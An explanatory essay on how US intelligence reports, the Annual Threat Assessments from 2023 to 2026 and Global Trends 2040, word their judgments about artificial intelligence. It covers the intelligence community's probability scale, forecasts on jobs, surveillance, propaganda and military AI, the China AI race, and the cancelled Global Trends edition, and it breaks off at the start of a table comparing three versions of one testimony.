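# How US intelligence assessments describe artificial intelligence: the Annual Threat Assessments and Global Trends 2040

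## What are these documents, and how do they express uncertainty?

Most of what US intelligence agencies have said publicly about artificial intelligence (AI) appears in two series of documents. The Annual Threat Assessment (ATA) is a yearly report to Congress on threats to the United States, and it looks about a year ahead. Global Trends, begun in 1997, is a series of long-range studies of how the world might look about two decades later. Neither series is mainly about AI, and both also cover subjects such as migration, war and the world economy. How much weight a statement about AI deserves in either series depends on whose view it expresses and how sure the analysts meant to sound.

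### The institutions

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) publishes the ATA. Congress set up the office after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and ODNI's *About* traces the idea to the July 2004 report of the commission that investigated the attacks. The Director is the President's principal adviser on intelligence and heads the Intelligence Community (IC), the 18 government organisations that do intelligence work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), nine of the 18 belong to the Department of Defense and seven, including the FBI's intelligence branch, belong to other departments. The other two, ODNI itself and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), belong to no department.

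The National Intelligence Council (NIC), a body of senior analysts inside ODNI, produces Global Trends and prepares the ATA with the agencies. The NIC was established in 1979, before ODNI. Its members, the National Intelligence Officers, are experts on a region or a theme. According to ODNI's *Who We Are*, they coordinate the assessments of the entire community, and most of their work stays classified. Coordinating a text means circulating it among the agencies until they have reviewed and agreed to it. Agreement among many organisations gives the wording weight but may also make it blander.

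### The Annual Threat Assessment

Congress requires the ATA under Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, now part of the U.S. Code. The Director must submit a report on worldwide threats to the intelligence and armed services committees of both chambers by the first Monday of February each year, and must prepare it "in coordination with the heads of the elements of the intelligence community". The committees may then call the Director to testify in an open hearing, followed immediately by a closed one for anything the Director cannot say in public. In March 2026, Gabbard presented that year's report to the Senate intelligence committee as Director, alongside the heads of the CIA, the FBI and two defence agencies (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

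ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) is dated the first Monday in February, the deadline for the report, but the next two editions came out in March. All three cover the most direct and serious threats "primarily during the next year". ODNI notes in the 2024 edition that it is not an exhaustive assessment of all global challenges, so the omission of a subject does not mean that ODNI judged it harmless.

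The foreword to ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) calls the report the community's "official, coordinated evaluation" of threats, while the foreword to the 2026 edition calls it the "official evaluation". The change probably means little, because Section 617 still requires the Director to work with the agency heads, and ODNI states in the 2026 foreword that the NIC worked with all parts of the community.

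The next ATA is due on 1 February 2027, and conditions have changed since the last. Jay Clayton is now Director, and *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that he also took charge of AI policy at the White House in October 2026. He now answers for the community's judgments on AI while having his own AI policy to defend. Intelligence Online's *Sur fond de tensions avec la CIA, le DNI Jay Clayton peine* (2026) described the CIA as reluctant to lend staff to the NIC and reported that bad relations were disrupting strategic analysis for the White House and Congress. No ATA has yet appeared under these conditions, so their effect on the text is unknown.

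### Global Trends

The National Intelligence Council times *Global Trends* to reach policymakers early in a presidential term, while they are drafting a national security strategy. The seventh and latest edition, *Global Trends 2040*, came out in March 2021. According to the introduction, the council's Strategic Futures Group reviewed earlier editions, commissioned research and talked to people well outside government, including academics, high-school students in Washington and civil society organisations in Africa.

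The analysis in Global Trends 2040 becomes less certain as it proceeds. It begins with four structural forces (demographics, environment, economics and technology) on which the group thinks it can offer projections "with a reasonable degree of confidence". It then considers how those forces will affect societies, states and the international system, where human choices make the outcome less certain. It ends with five scenarios for the world in 2040, which are intended to widen the reader's sense of what could happen rather than to predict it. A scenario that does not come about is therefore not a mistake in the way a failed forecast is.

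Statements about AI in an ATA represent the view of the whole intelligence community, while those in Global Trends represent only the NIC's. The NIC says that Global Trends is not "the official, coordinated view of the US Intelligence Community", nor US policy, and that it is "necessarily more speculative than most intelligence assessments".

### The scale of probability words

Analysts across the intelligence community follow Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The version in force is ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as amended, which James Clapper signed as Director in January 2015. Analysts must express likelihood using terms from one of two parallel sets, each with seven steps.

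| First set of terms | Second set of terms | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable (improbably) | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable (probably) | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The later amendments deal with matters such as training and the ombuds who hears complaints about bias. They don't change the scale in the version of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* that Clapper first signed. ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, on the office's archived website, still lists the directive, under a notice that the community's policies are under review.

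The ranges vary in width, and some of the words are weaker than they sound. "Likely" covers 25 percentage points, starting at 55 per cent, just above even odds. "Unlikely" can describe an event with a probability as high as 45 per cent. The scale has no word for 0 or 100 per cent.

The words have not always had these values. On the present scale 90 per cent is "very likely", but Sherman Kent, a pioneer of US intelligence estimates, used "almost certainly" for about that probability in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In his example, a briefer describes an airfield where every aircraft is military and the layout resembles that of known military airfields. The evidence is strong but circumstantial, so the briefer says it is "almost certainly" a military airfield.

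ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use only one set of terms and requires a disclaimer from those who mix them. The public ATAs do mix them. The 2025 edition says that a Chinese aircraft carrier is "likely" to be ready for service that year, and in the next sentence that China's rocket force "probably" is fielding a new missile. Both words stand for the same range of probability. Analysts use the scale for forecasts and also, as in the missile example, for things that are already true or false but that they are unsure about.

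### Probability and confidence

The directive distinguishes the probability of an event or development from analysts' confidence in the basis for their judgment. That confidence depends on the judgment's logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analysts' understanding of the topic. Analysts usually rate it as high, moderate or low, but the directive does not define these levels or assign them percentages.

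Suppose a harbour has frozen over by the end of January in 140 of the past 200 winters. If nothing else has changed, the chance of a freeze next January is about 70 per cent. A second harbour has only ten winters of records and froze in seven of them, so the best estimate is again 70 per cent. A freeze is "likely" at both harbours. But one more winter without ice would lower the first estimate only to 69.7 per cent (140 in 201), and the second to 63.6 per cent (7 in 11). An analyst could therefore have high confidence in the first estimate but should have much less in the second.

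Analysts can therefore have high confidence that an event is unlikely, or that it has an even chance of happening. For example, we can be sure that a fair coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land.

Under the directive, analysts must not state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. ODNI's stated reason is "to avoid confusion". Many readers would take "We have high confidence that the harbour is likely to freeze" to mean that a freeze is close to certain, because they would read "high" as strengthening "likely". "We have low confidence that a freeze is very likely" sounds like a contradiction, but it makes sense if the few available records strongly suggest a freeze. Analysts can avoid both problems by writing one sentence about how likely the harbour is to freeze and another about the records behind that judgment.

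### Four kinds of sentence

Much of the text in the ATAs and Global Trends contains no word from the scale. Sorting sentences into four kinds, shown here with the invented harbour, helps in judging claims about AI.

| Kind of sentence | Typical wording | Example | Can a reader score it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded judgment | "likely", "probably", "almost certainly" | The harbour will likely freeze before February. | Yes, but fairly only in groups |
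| Unhedged prediction | "will" | The harbour will freeze before February. | Yes, one by one |
| Possibility wording | "could", "may", "has the potential to" | The harbour could freeze before February. | No |
| Statement of fact, or of what ought to be done | "is", "has"; "should", "must" | The harbour froze last January. The port should buy an icebreaker. | Not as a forecast: a fact is open to checking at once, and advice is neither true nor false |

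The directive is meant to produce graded judgments, but it is hard to prove a single one wrong. If an analyst says a harbour is "likely" to freeze and it stays open, the analyst can point out that "likely" allows for a failure at least one time in five. A fairer test uses many judgments. Of twenty separate events that analysts call "likely", about 11 to 16 should happen. Forecasters also use the Brier score, which is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Using the middle of the "likely" range, 67.5 per cent, the analyst scores about 0.11 if the harbour freezes and about 0.46 if it stays open. The higher score counts against the analyst but does not prove the judgment wrong. Both tests are weak when there are only a handful of judgments.

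A bare "will" is riskier for its author, because it expresses more certainty than any term on the scale and one clear failure refutes it. "Will likely", which is common in the ATAs, counts as a graded judgment. The risk of a bare "will" is often smaller than it looks, because many such sentences concern intentions or the continuation of something already under way. In the 2025 assessment, for example, ODNI writes that the Islamic State group "will seek to exploit" the fall of the Asad regime in Syria, and almost any activity by the group there would bear that out. Leaving out a date also makes a prediction harder to refute. "The harbour will freeze" can never be proved wrong, since there is always another winter. ODNI seems aware of the problem, for the directive asks analysts to address the timing and nature of an outcome as well as its likelihood.

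A statement that something "could" happen cannot be proved wrong by later events. The same 2025 assessment warns that the group's branches "could exploit vulnerable travel routes", which is compatible with a chance of 2 per cent or of 90, and is true whether or not they ever do so. Such statements can still be useful to readers who want to prepare for a grave event whatever its probability, but they cannot be counted later as successful or failed forecasts.

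Clear cases of fact and advice are easy to recognise. In the 2025 assessment, for example, ODNI reports as fact that criminals attacked a large US healthcare payment processor in mid-2024. The directive requires analysts to separate such information from their own assumptions and judgments, but the two are not always easy to tell apart. The statement that China "presents the most comprehensive and robust military threat" to the United States is worded as a fact but is a judgment without a grade. Advice is rarer, since the NIC says it does not advocate policy in Global Trends. But in the foreword to the 2026 assessment, ODNI writes that "we should be cautious" about treating every problem in the world as a direct threat.

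Conditional claims are harder to check against events. In 2024, ODNI wrote that China would consider aggressive cyber operations against US infrastructure if it believed a major conflict was imminent. Until China believes that, events can't count as evidence for or against the claim.

### What a public version leaves out

Under the directive, analysts should describe the sources behind a judgment, say how good they are, weigh alternative explanations and name the signs that would change the assessment. A public ATA includes little of this. ODNI occasionally cites open data, such as the US public health agency's overdose figures, but it gives no source for the sentence about China's new missile. Readers cannot tell whether the "probably" in that sentence is based on satellite images, an informer or an inference from Chinese publications.

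Disagreement among the agencies is also hard to see. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Intelligence Council (NIC)*, the law requires the NIC to include the agencies' alternative views in its National Intelligence Estimates, the formal and usually secret papers that are its main product. Section 617 does not require this for the ATA, so an agreed sentence there may reflect real consensus or just wording weak enough that nobody objected.

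The directive calls for analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier published ones, but a new edition may change a verb or drop a paragraph without explanation. Readers can then find the change only by comparing editions. Even so, they may not learn the reason for it, because new evidence, a new editor or a new administration could each lead to the same change.

A classified version may contain more information. Section 617 allows a classified annex, but only to protect intelligence sources and methods, and the NIC offers policymakers further information "in a classified setting" in the forewords of the 2024, 2025 and 2026 assessments. A vague public sentence about a technology is therefore weak evidence that the agencies know little about it, but it isn't evidence that they know a great deal. A reader without a clearance has no good reason to assume that an annex contains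 proof of a public claim.

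## What does Global Trends 2040 say about AI, and why has no later edition appeared?

The National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends 2040* in 2021, about twenty months before ChatGPT came out. *Global Trends 2040* covers AI mainly in a subsection of about two pages in its *Technology* chapter, alongside subsections on biotechnology and new materials, and has no separate chapter on AI. The figures on jobs are in the economics chapter, and most of what the council wrote about propaganda and the speed of war is in the chapter on the international system.

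### Capabilities and spread

The council defines AI as "the demonstration of cognition and creative problem solving by machines". The definition covers narrow AI, which handles one particular kind of problem, and also artificial general intelligence (AGI), a future system that may equal or surpass people at understanding and learning.

Nearly all the predictions concern narrow AI. The National Intelligence Council expects that by 2040, AI applications combined with other technologies will benefit almost every aspect of life. Its examples are fairly modest: better healthcare, safer transport, personalised education, improved software for everyday tasks and higher crop yields. Elsewhere in the chapter, it adds medical treatments that AI tailors to a patient's genetic data, and faster development of new materials.

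The council attributes this progress to more high-quality data, more computing power and faster communication links. It discusses data at the greatest length, predicting that companies and countries that already invest in collecting, classifying and storing data will have an advantage, and that control of data will become a subject of conflict. It expects many new AI developments to be available worldwide, but says countries that can afford to develop and adopt AI now will gain disproportionately. The council also warns that AI systems reach decisions in opaque ways, which makes bias and unexpected outcomes more likely, and that adversaries may tamper with a system's data to skew its output.

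### Jobs and productivity

Most of the numbers are in the economics chapter, and nearly all of them come from outside studies. Some of these studies estimate that automation could eliminate 9 per cent of existing jobs and radically change about a third over 15 to 20 years. The World Economic Forum estimated that automation would create 97 million jobs and displace 85 million by 2025, a net gain of 12 million.

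The National Intelligence Council says new technologies are "likely" to create more jobs than they destroy over the twenty years, "judging from past episodes". This forecast depends on whether AI resembles the earlier technologies, and the council concedes in a box headed "Could 2040 be jobless?" that it might not. The council writes that AI appears likely to follow the usual pattern, though total employment may fall at first if old jobs disappear faster than new ones arrive. It adds that some economists wonder whether machines will improve so rapidly that the losses persist. It gives no probability for that outcome, but on the intelligence community's scale "likely" leaves a 20 to 45 per cent chance that the jobs forecast is wrong, which is a large chance for something so serious.

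The council also expects automation to affect different workers. In the previous two decades it had mostly replaced middle-skill workers such as machine operators, metal workers and office clerks, but it "may increasingly affect" doctors, lawyers, engineers and university teachers. Even if new jobs are plentiful, people who lose their jobs may lack the skills for the new ones and spend longer out of work.

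Automation threatens workers less in some ageing countries. If retirement ages stay the same, the working-age population will shrink over two decades by 23 per cent in South Korea, 19 per cent in Japan and 11 per cent in China. Companies there will want machines to replace or assist workers who are retiring anyway, so the council is almost certain that automation will spread quickly in such economies. Countries with a growing young workforce are likely to lose more jobs, or face more pressure on wages, from the same amount of automation.

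The council is cautious about AI's effect on productivity. Growth in output per worker had slowed in most economies despite large advances in technology, and AI "could reverse this trend", perhaps after a delay like the one that followed electrification. According to one study it cites, AI could add 1.2 per cent a year to world output if 70 per cent of companies adopted some form of it by 2030. Over ten years, that would make the world economy about 13 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. Governments in the countries that benefited could use the gains for public services, debt or the costs of an ageing population.

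### Surveillance and disinformation

Global Trends 2040 reports that at least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance technology by 2018, and that both Chinese and Western companies were supplying it. The National Intelligence Council calls the technology a double-edged sword because the same system can help a government reduce crime and also monitor and repress its population. The council expects China to seek to export more of the technology, which would support friendly governments and give Beijing leverage over them.

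Global Trends 2040 says that, in the longer term, privacy and anonymity "may effectively disappear by choice or government mandate" as networks of sensors and connected devices track people's personal and professional lives. It predicts that crimes surveillance can detect will become less common, while new crimes, and possibly new forms of discrimination, could arise.

The council writes that synthetic media could destabilise societies at a speed and scale far beyond the problems of 2021. A box on "AI-powered propaganda" explains that propagandists already use data on consumer behaviour to aim messages at small groups. With AI, they could tailor messages to individuals across very large audiences, predict the reactions and adjust the messages almost at once. The council is almost certain that states and other groups will be able to use such tools to influence populations, and it thinks China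 and Russia are likely to use new technology to make their campaigns harder to detect. It does not estimate whether this would change many people's minds.

### War and the race with China

The National Intelligence Council says AI "will confer strong advantages" on countries that build it into their armed forces, by improving existing weapons, defences and security systems. Opponents are likely to respond with techniques for confusing an AI system's decision-making.

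Global Trends 2040 says that cheap sensors could give armed forces far more information by 2040, but that without AI many of them will most likely struggle to turn it into options for political leaders. Wars between states are also likely to escalate faster and with less warning, leaving commanders less time to respond and putting them under pressure to delegate or even automate some decisions. The National Intelligence Council judges that this speed is likely to raise the risk of miscalculation or of accidental escalation to full-scale war. In a graphic, it lists AI decision-making among the factors that make conflict between major powers more likely, and leaders' fear of the losses and the deterrent effect of nuclear weapons as factors that make it less likely.

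Global Trends 2040 says governments may struggle to agree on arms control for AI because they define the technology differently, the same systems have civilian uses, and private, often international, companies develop them. It also raises concerns about smaller groups, since a single terrorist using AI-guided delivery vehicles could strike dozens of targets in one incident.

The council presents technology as part of the wider rivalry between the United States and China and does not predict which country will win. State-led economies may be better at concentrating resources, including data, but may lack the benefits of more open and competitive economies. Technological leadership takes decades of investment in people, knowledge and supply chains, so those who invest now are likely to lead in 2040. The contest could produce "new technological leaders or hegemonies in the 2030s". Companies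 complicate the contest because the largest rival some states in resources and influence, and their interest in selling worldwide can conflict with a government's interest in controlling a technology.

### General AI and "runaway AI"

The council mentions AGI only briefly. A graphic places milestones of narrow AI, from aircraft autopilots and spam filters to autonomous vehicles, on a timeline from 1970 to 2060. AGI appears above them with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The council gives no date or probability for AGI and doesn't discuss how it would affect the labour market or the military balance.

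Global Trends 2040 mentions AI as a threat to human survival in the last paragraph of its technology chapter, under the heading "Existential Risks". The National Intelligence Council writes that technological advances may increase the number of threats that "could damage life on a global scale", and it includes AI among them: "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war." "Anthropomorphic" (human-shaped) is presumably a mistake for "anthropogenic" (human-caused).

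The next sentence describes these as "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, though planning in advance can provide some resilience. "Low-probability" isn't a term on the intelligence community's scale and could mean one in ten or one in a million. It also covers four very different dangers. The council does not define "runaway AI", explain how it might come about or connect it with the graphic on AGI. It listed AI as an existential risk in 2021 without publishing an assessment to support this.

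### AI in the five scenarios

The scenarios are short imagined histories, told from the year 2040. AI has its largest role in "Renaissance of Democracies". Research institutes, governments and companies in the richer democracies coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields after the COVID-19 vaccines succeed. A decade of breakthroughs raises productivity and sets off an economic boom, which pays for better public services and restores trust in government. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead in AI and several other technologies and set the international standards for them. China and Russia fall behind because repression has driven away their scientists and entrepreneurs.

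In "Separate Silos," the world economy breaks into rival blocs. Advances in AI, energy technology and 3D printing help some blocs manage on their own, but innovation then declines because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or collaborate across borders.

Technology plays a smaller role in the other three scenarios. In "A World Adrift", it fails to solve the world's problems, while China sets technical standards that suit its own development and helps other governments with domestic surveillance. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily but still compete for technological dominance. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global famine prompts the European Union and China to lead a coalition to address climate change and poverty, and states and companies direct their technology towards food, climate and health.

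In the five scenarios of Global Trends 2040, AI is a tool whose benefits depend on politics and trade. No scenario's plot depends on AGI or on an AI system that escapes control. The National Intelligence Council built the scenarios from three questions: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. It did not include a question about the pace of AI progress, although it had called the arrival of AGI unclear.

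### How firmly the council words its claims

The ten claims below cover the main subjects, sorted into the four kinds of sentence. The percentages are those of the intelligence community's scale.

| Claim about AI | Key words | Kind of sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Automation, including AI, spreads quickly in ageing economies | "almost certainly will" | Graded judgment (95–99%) |
| Authoritarian governments exploit more data to monitor their populations | "are likely to" | Graded judgment (55–80%) |
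| Techniques for confusing military AI emerge | "are likely to" | Graded judgment (55–80%) |
| AI applications benefit almost every aspect of life by 2040 | "will" | Unhedged prediction |
| AI transforms almost all industries | "will" | Unhedged prediction |
| AI gives strong advantages to armed forces that adopt it | "will" | Unhedged prediction |
| A future system matches or exceeds human understanding | "may" | Possibility wording |
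| Propagandists use AI to adapt messages in near real time | "could" | Possibility wording |
| At least 74 countries had adopted AI surveillance by 2018 | "adopted by" | Statement of fact |
| Human-caused existential risks include runaway AI | "include" | Statement of fact, in form |

The ten claims are not a random sample, so the number in each group means little. Which claims get which wording is more informative. The boldest verb, a bare "will", appears in the vaguest claims. For example, nobody can measure whether AI benefits "almost every aspect of life", and someone could defend that claim in 2040 even if AI progress had stopped in 2021. The graded judgments mostly concern what governments and companies would do with technology they already had or could foresee. The AGI claim has only "may", although a probability would have been most useful there.

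This is partly understandable, since the National Intelligence Council admits at the start of the chapter that timelines are uncertain and that it is hard to foresee how basic science will lead to applications. The council's stated confidence in projecting technology trends seems fair for the spread of existing tools, but it had much less basis for confidence about how capable those tools would become.

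In the two previous editions, the National Intelligence Council treated AI mostly as a matter of automation. *Global Trends 2030* (2012) grouped robots and autonomous vehicles with other manufacturing technologies. *Global Trends Paradox of Progress* (2017) named AI itself and warned that AI and automation might change industries faster than economies could adjust. The 2021 edition kept the concern about jobs and placed it alongside longer treatments of surveillance, propaganda and war.

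### The cancelled edition

The next edition was due in 2025, and the Strategic Futures Group had drafted it. Tulsi Gabbard, who became Director of National Intelligence that February, never released it.

Relations between Gabbard and the NIC were already bad. She removed the council's acting chair, Michael Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof, according to a news report that LeadingAge Ohio, an association of care providers, shared with its members. Langan-Riekhof directed the Strategic Futures Group when it produced the 2021 edition. In June, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that Gabbard had added layers of review for reports written jointly by several agencies. Her acting chief of staff had earlier pushed for changes to an NIC report that cast doubt on the White House's claims about links between a Venezuelan gang and the Venezuelan government.

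On 20 August 2025 Gabbard announced a reorganisation that would cut her office to about 1,300 staff, from nearly 2,000 in February, according to Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025). It abolished the Strategic Futures Group. ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the changes explains the closure by alleging that members of the intelligence community's "deep state" had used the group to push a partisan agenda. It says Gabbard's team had reviewed the draft and found that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to promote an agenda that "ran counter to all of the current President's national security priorities".

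Jake Sullivan, who was national security adviser under President Biden, denied that Global Trends had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on the analysts' professionalism "offensive and wrong". Other former officials pointed to climate change, a regular subject of the series, as an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent* cites *The New York Times* for both responses. Paul Pillar, a former CIA analyst who once served on the NIC, argued in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future* (*The National Interest*, 2025) that earlier editions had shown foresight about pandemics and rising migration. Three other critics, in a *Foreign Policy* article quoted by The Center for Climate & Security, said the government was destroying its capacity to analyse future trends in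 AI and other subjects.

Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the draft. ODNI doesn't quote it or name a specific breach of the intelligence community's standards. Those standards require analysis to be independent of political considerations, so a conflict with the President's priorities is not evidence of a breach. Sullivan is not a neutral judge, because he served in the administration under which the group did much of the work. His denial also concerns the series as a whole, which could have a sound record even if the 2025 draft was flawed.

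The draft's AI content is unknown. Neither ODNI nor the former officials who replied to its charges mentioned it in their public dispute, which has been about climate. There is no sign that it played any part in the decision.

No successor to Global Trends 2040 had appeared by early December 2026. The NIC still contributes to public writing on AI through the Annual Threat Assessment, which gave the subject its own section in March 2026. But that report looks only about a year ahead. Straight Arrow News notes that the staff need months of work under one administration to have a Global Trends edition ready for the next. An edition for the president who takes office in January 2029 would therefore need a new team at work by 2028.

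## What have the Annual Threat Assessments said about AI and about China?

Every Annual Threat Assessment from 2023 to 2026 discusses AI. ODNI first put it in a general section on technology, moved it to the pages on individual countries in 2025, and in 2026 grouped it with quantum computing in a main category of the report. These moves matter because a report arranged by country has no obvious place for a danger that doesn't come from a particular country.

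### The editions from 2023 to 2025

ODNI was warning publicly about AI before ChatGPT came out. In January 2019 Dan Coats, then Director, told the Senate that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes, which are convincing but false recordings, in influence campaigns. The 2023 edition is dated 6 February, about ten weeks after ChatGPT's release. In it, ODNI wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". It said only that the combination of fast computers, large datasets and machine learning "could have broad yet unidentified consequences". It was firmer about repression, judging that governments were likely to learn quickly how to exploit new tools, particularly automated surveillance.

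In 2024 ODNI opened its "Disruptive Technology" section with a milder version of the earlier sentence about AI and biotechnology. The new sentence describes their spread as making it "challenging" to shape norms on civil liberties, privacy and ethics, and no longer mentions dangerous outcomes. A few lines later, ODNI writes that AI is moving into its "industrial age", with "potentially huge economic impacts" and unintended consequences ranging from "rampant deepfakes and misinformation" to AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons.

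It is hard to tell how seriously the analysts took the viruses and the weapons. The word "potentially" appears next to the economic impacts and may or may not also apply to the unintended consequences, so ODNI could be saying only that these things might happen, or predicting outright that they will, without giving a date. ODNI does not explain how AI would help anyone make a chemical weapon, though it does describe how machine-learning models speed up the search for medicines by predicting how a compound will behave before anyone tests it in a laboratory. Someone could in principle search for poisons in a similar way, but ODNI presents drug discovery only as a matter of economic competition.

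The clearest AI forecast in the 2024 edition concerns repression abroad and includes both a likelihood and a rough time frame. ODNI judges that governments are "likely" to use intrusive new technologies, including generative AI, against critics and emigrants in other countries "during the next several years". The edition also reports that at least 74 countries bought commercial spyware between 2011 and 2023, which shows demand for such tools but is weak evidence about generative AI.

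Most of the other AI material in the 2024 assessment reports facts about China and Russia. The Chinese military was researching AI for missile guidance, target identification and autonomous systems. Chinese propagandists were experimenting with generative AI, and a Chinese state-owned company planned to invest at least $13.7 billion in AI and other new industries. Russia was making deepfakes and developing the ability to fool experts with them.

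The 2025 edition has no general section on technology. ODNI arranged it by actor, with criminals and terrorists first and then China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. AI comes up only under China and Russia. The earlier references to viruses, chemical weapons and the use of generative AI against critics abroad are gone. ODNI doesn't say whether the analysts changed their minds or the new arrangement left no place to discuss unintended consequences.

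In its section on China, ODNI reports a "boom in generative AI" and says that Chinese firms already lead the world in voice and image recognition, video analysis and mass surveillance. The sentence about firms comes almost word for word from the 2024 edition and concerns technologies that were mature before ChatGPT. ODNI does not say how Chinese language models compared with American ones. As an example of AI in propaganda, it reports that in 2024 pro-China accounts used AI-generated newsreaders and profile pictures to stir up arguments about drugs, immigration and abortion. ODNI thinks Beijing is likely to feel emboldened to run such campaigns more often as AI makes them more effective and harder to detect.

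The pages on Russia are shorter and describe a country with fewer resources for AI. ODNI calls Russia's AI applications "nascent" and says its few chipmakers have mastered only a generation of chips far behind the world leaders. But Russia was also using AI in its war in Ukraine, including in equipment against drones, and ODNI judges that this military use "probably will further hone" Russian tactics for any future conflict with the United States or its NATO allies. ODNI now describes Russia's deepfakes, which were still developing in 2024, as "highly-capable".

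### The 2026 edition

Technology became one of the Annual Threat Assessment's three main categories in 2026, as Wang (2026) noted in *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* on Lawfare. The other two are the homeland and "diverse threat vectors", which covers topics ranging from space weapons to the Middle East. The part on AI fills about one page of the 34-page assessment.

ODNI calls AI "a defining technology for the 21st century" and says its impact on all industries will increase. Armed forces have already used it in recent conflicts "to influence targeting and streamline decisionmaking". AI also "has the potential" to help design weapons, influence cyber operations and make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous. ODNI says advanced chips are important because they allow developers to train the largest models and only a few regions can make them.

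The statement about recent conflicts is the most concrete in the chapter, and ODNI states it as fact. But ODNI doesn't name a war, army or AI system, so readers can't judge how much difference AI made. ODNI also calls this use of AI "a significant shift in the nature of modern warfare", but writes three pages later that the "fundamental principles of warfare are unchanged". Both can be true if AI mainly changes the pace of fighting. In ODNI's example from Ukraine, which fits that reading, remotely operated and autonomous weapons have shortened the time each side takes to adapt, and new measures and countermeasures now appear within weeks.

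No sentence in the technology chapter contains "likely", "probably" or "almost certainly", though ODNI often uses those words elsewhere in the same edition, about migrants, missiles and satellites. The only judgment that mentions AI and includes such a term is in the overview of China. ODNI writes there that Beijing will likely keep working to make the United States depend on Chinese goods while speeding up efforts to reduce its own dependence in areas such as semiconductors and AI.

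The 2026 edition ranks AI higher than the 2025 edition did, but its claims about AI are less specific. It has no equivalent of the 2025 sentences on the Chinese military's plans for language models or China's difficulties in making advanced chips, and almost all mention of AI-made disinformation is gone. Although the 2025 edition has no chapter on AI, an official would learn more from it about what a particular adversary was doing with the technology.

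### Will China lead in AI by 2030?

In the 2025 edition, ODNI wrote that China "almost certainly has" a national strategy for AI. ODNI described the strategy as "designed to displace" the United States, so that by 2030 China would be the "most influential AI power" in the world. "Almost certainly" refers to whether the strategy exists, not whether it will succeed.

"Almost certainly" means a probability of 95 to 99 per cent on the intelligence community's scale. Here it applies to the judgement that China has a strategy. "Designed to" describes the strategy's purpose, and ODNI gives no probability that the strategy will succeed.

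ODNI's sentence leaves open how likely the strategy is to succeed, so two analysts who disagree about who will lead in 2030 could both accept it. The chance that the strategy both exists and succeeds is the chance that it exists, 95 to 99 per cent, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it exists. If one analyst gives the strategy a 10 per cent chance of success, the combined chance is between 9.5 and 9.9 per cent. If the other gives it 60 per cent, the combined chance is between 57 and 59.4 per cent.

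"Most influential" is also vague. It could mean having the best models, the most users, the largest share of exports or the most say over technical standards. A country with slightly weaker but much cheaper systems might lead on some of these measures and trail on others. ODNI doesn't specify which it means, so people could still disagree in 2030 about whether China had reached the goal.

China's government, the State Council, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017. China was to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020 and make major breakthroughs by 2025. By 2030 its AI was to be at a world-leading level overall, and the country was to be a main centre of AI innovation for the world. The plan states these goals in terms of China's own standing. ODNI's description of the strategy as "designed to displace" the United States is an inference, though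 a fair one, because a country can't take the lead without passing whoever holds it. The small remaining doubt in ODNI's "almost certainly" is probably about this purpose, since the plan itself is public.

On the same page of the 2025 edition, ODNI mentions one obstacle, saying that China "will face challenges" in making large quantities of good 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. ODNI discusses these chips in connection with phones and cryptocurrency and does not link the problem to the 2030 goal. The problem is a reason to doubt that China will meet the goal on time, but ODNI does not estimate how likely China is to do so.

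In the same paragraph, ODNI judges that China's military, the People's Liberation Army, "probably plans to use" large language models to deceive opponents, create fake news, imitate people and "enable attack networks". "Probably" means a likelihood of 55 to 80 per cent, compared with 95 per cent or more for the existence of the national strategy. The gap makes sense because governments announce industrial strategies but hide military plans. Both percentages apply to the existence of a plan. ODNI does not estimate whether the army will carry out its plan or whether the fake news would persuade anyone.

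In the 2026 edition, ODNI writes that China is "the most capable competitor" in AI and "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". The earlier wording referred to a strategy rather than an aim, and to the most influential power rather than the leader. The new sentence sounds more definite because the hedge has been removed, but it still describes only what China wants. In the same paragraph, ODNI says the United States leads in AI innovation, including chip design. It credits China with a large talent pool, extensive data, government funding and a growing number of foreign partnerships, and with driving AI adoption "at scale".

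The 2026 edition says that China wants unification with Taiwan, preferably without force, that it is not planning an invasion in 2027, and that Chinese officials recognise a "high risk of failure" if they did invade. On AI, ODNI describes only what China wants, not how likely it is to succeed. Citing either edition as a forecast that China will overtake the United States in AI adds a judgment that the agencies did not publish.

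### Three texts of one testimony

Gabbard, then Director, presented the 2026 assessment to Congress. Her statement exists in three texts, which differ on AI in several places: the written version for the Senate hearing of 18 March, what she said there, and what she told the House intelligence committee the next day. ODNI published the House statement as *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026).

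| Point | Written text | Senate, as spoken | House, as spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
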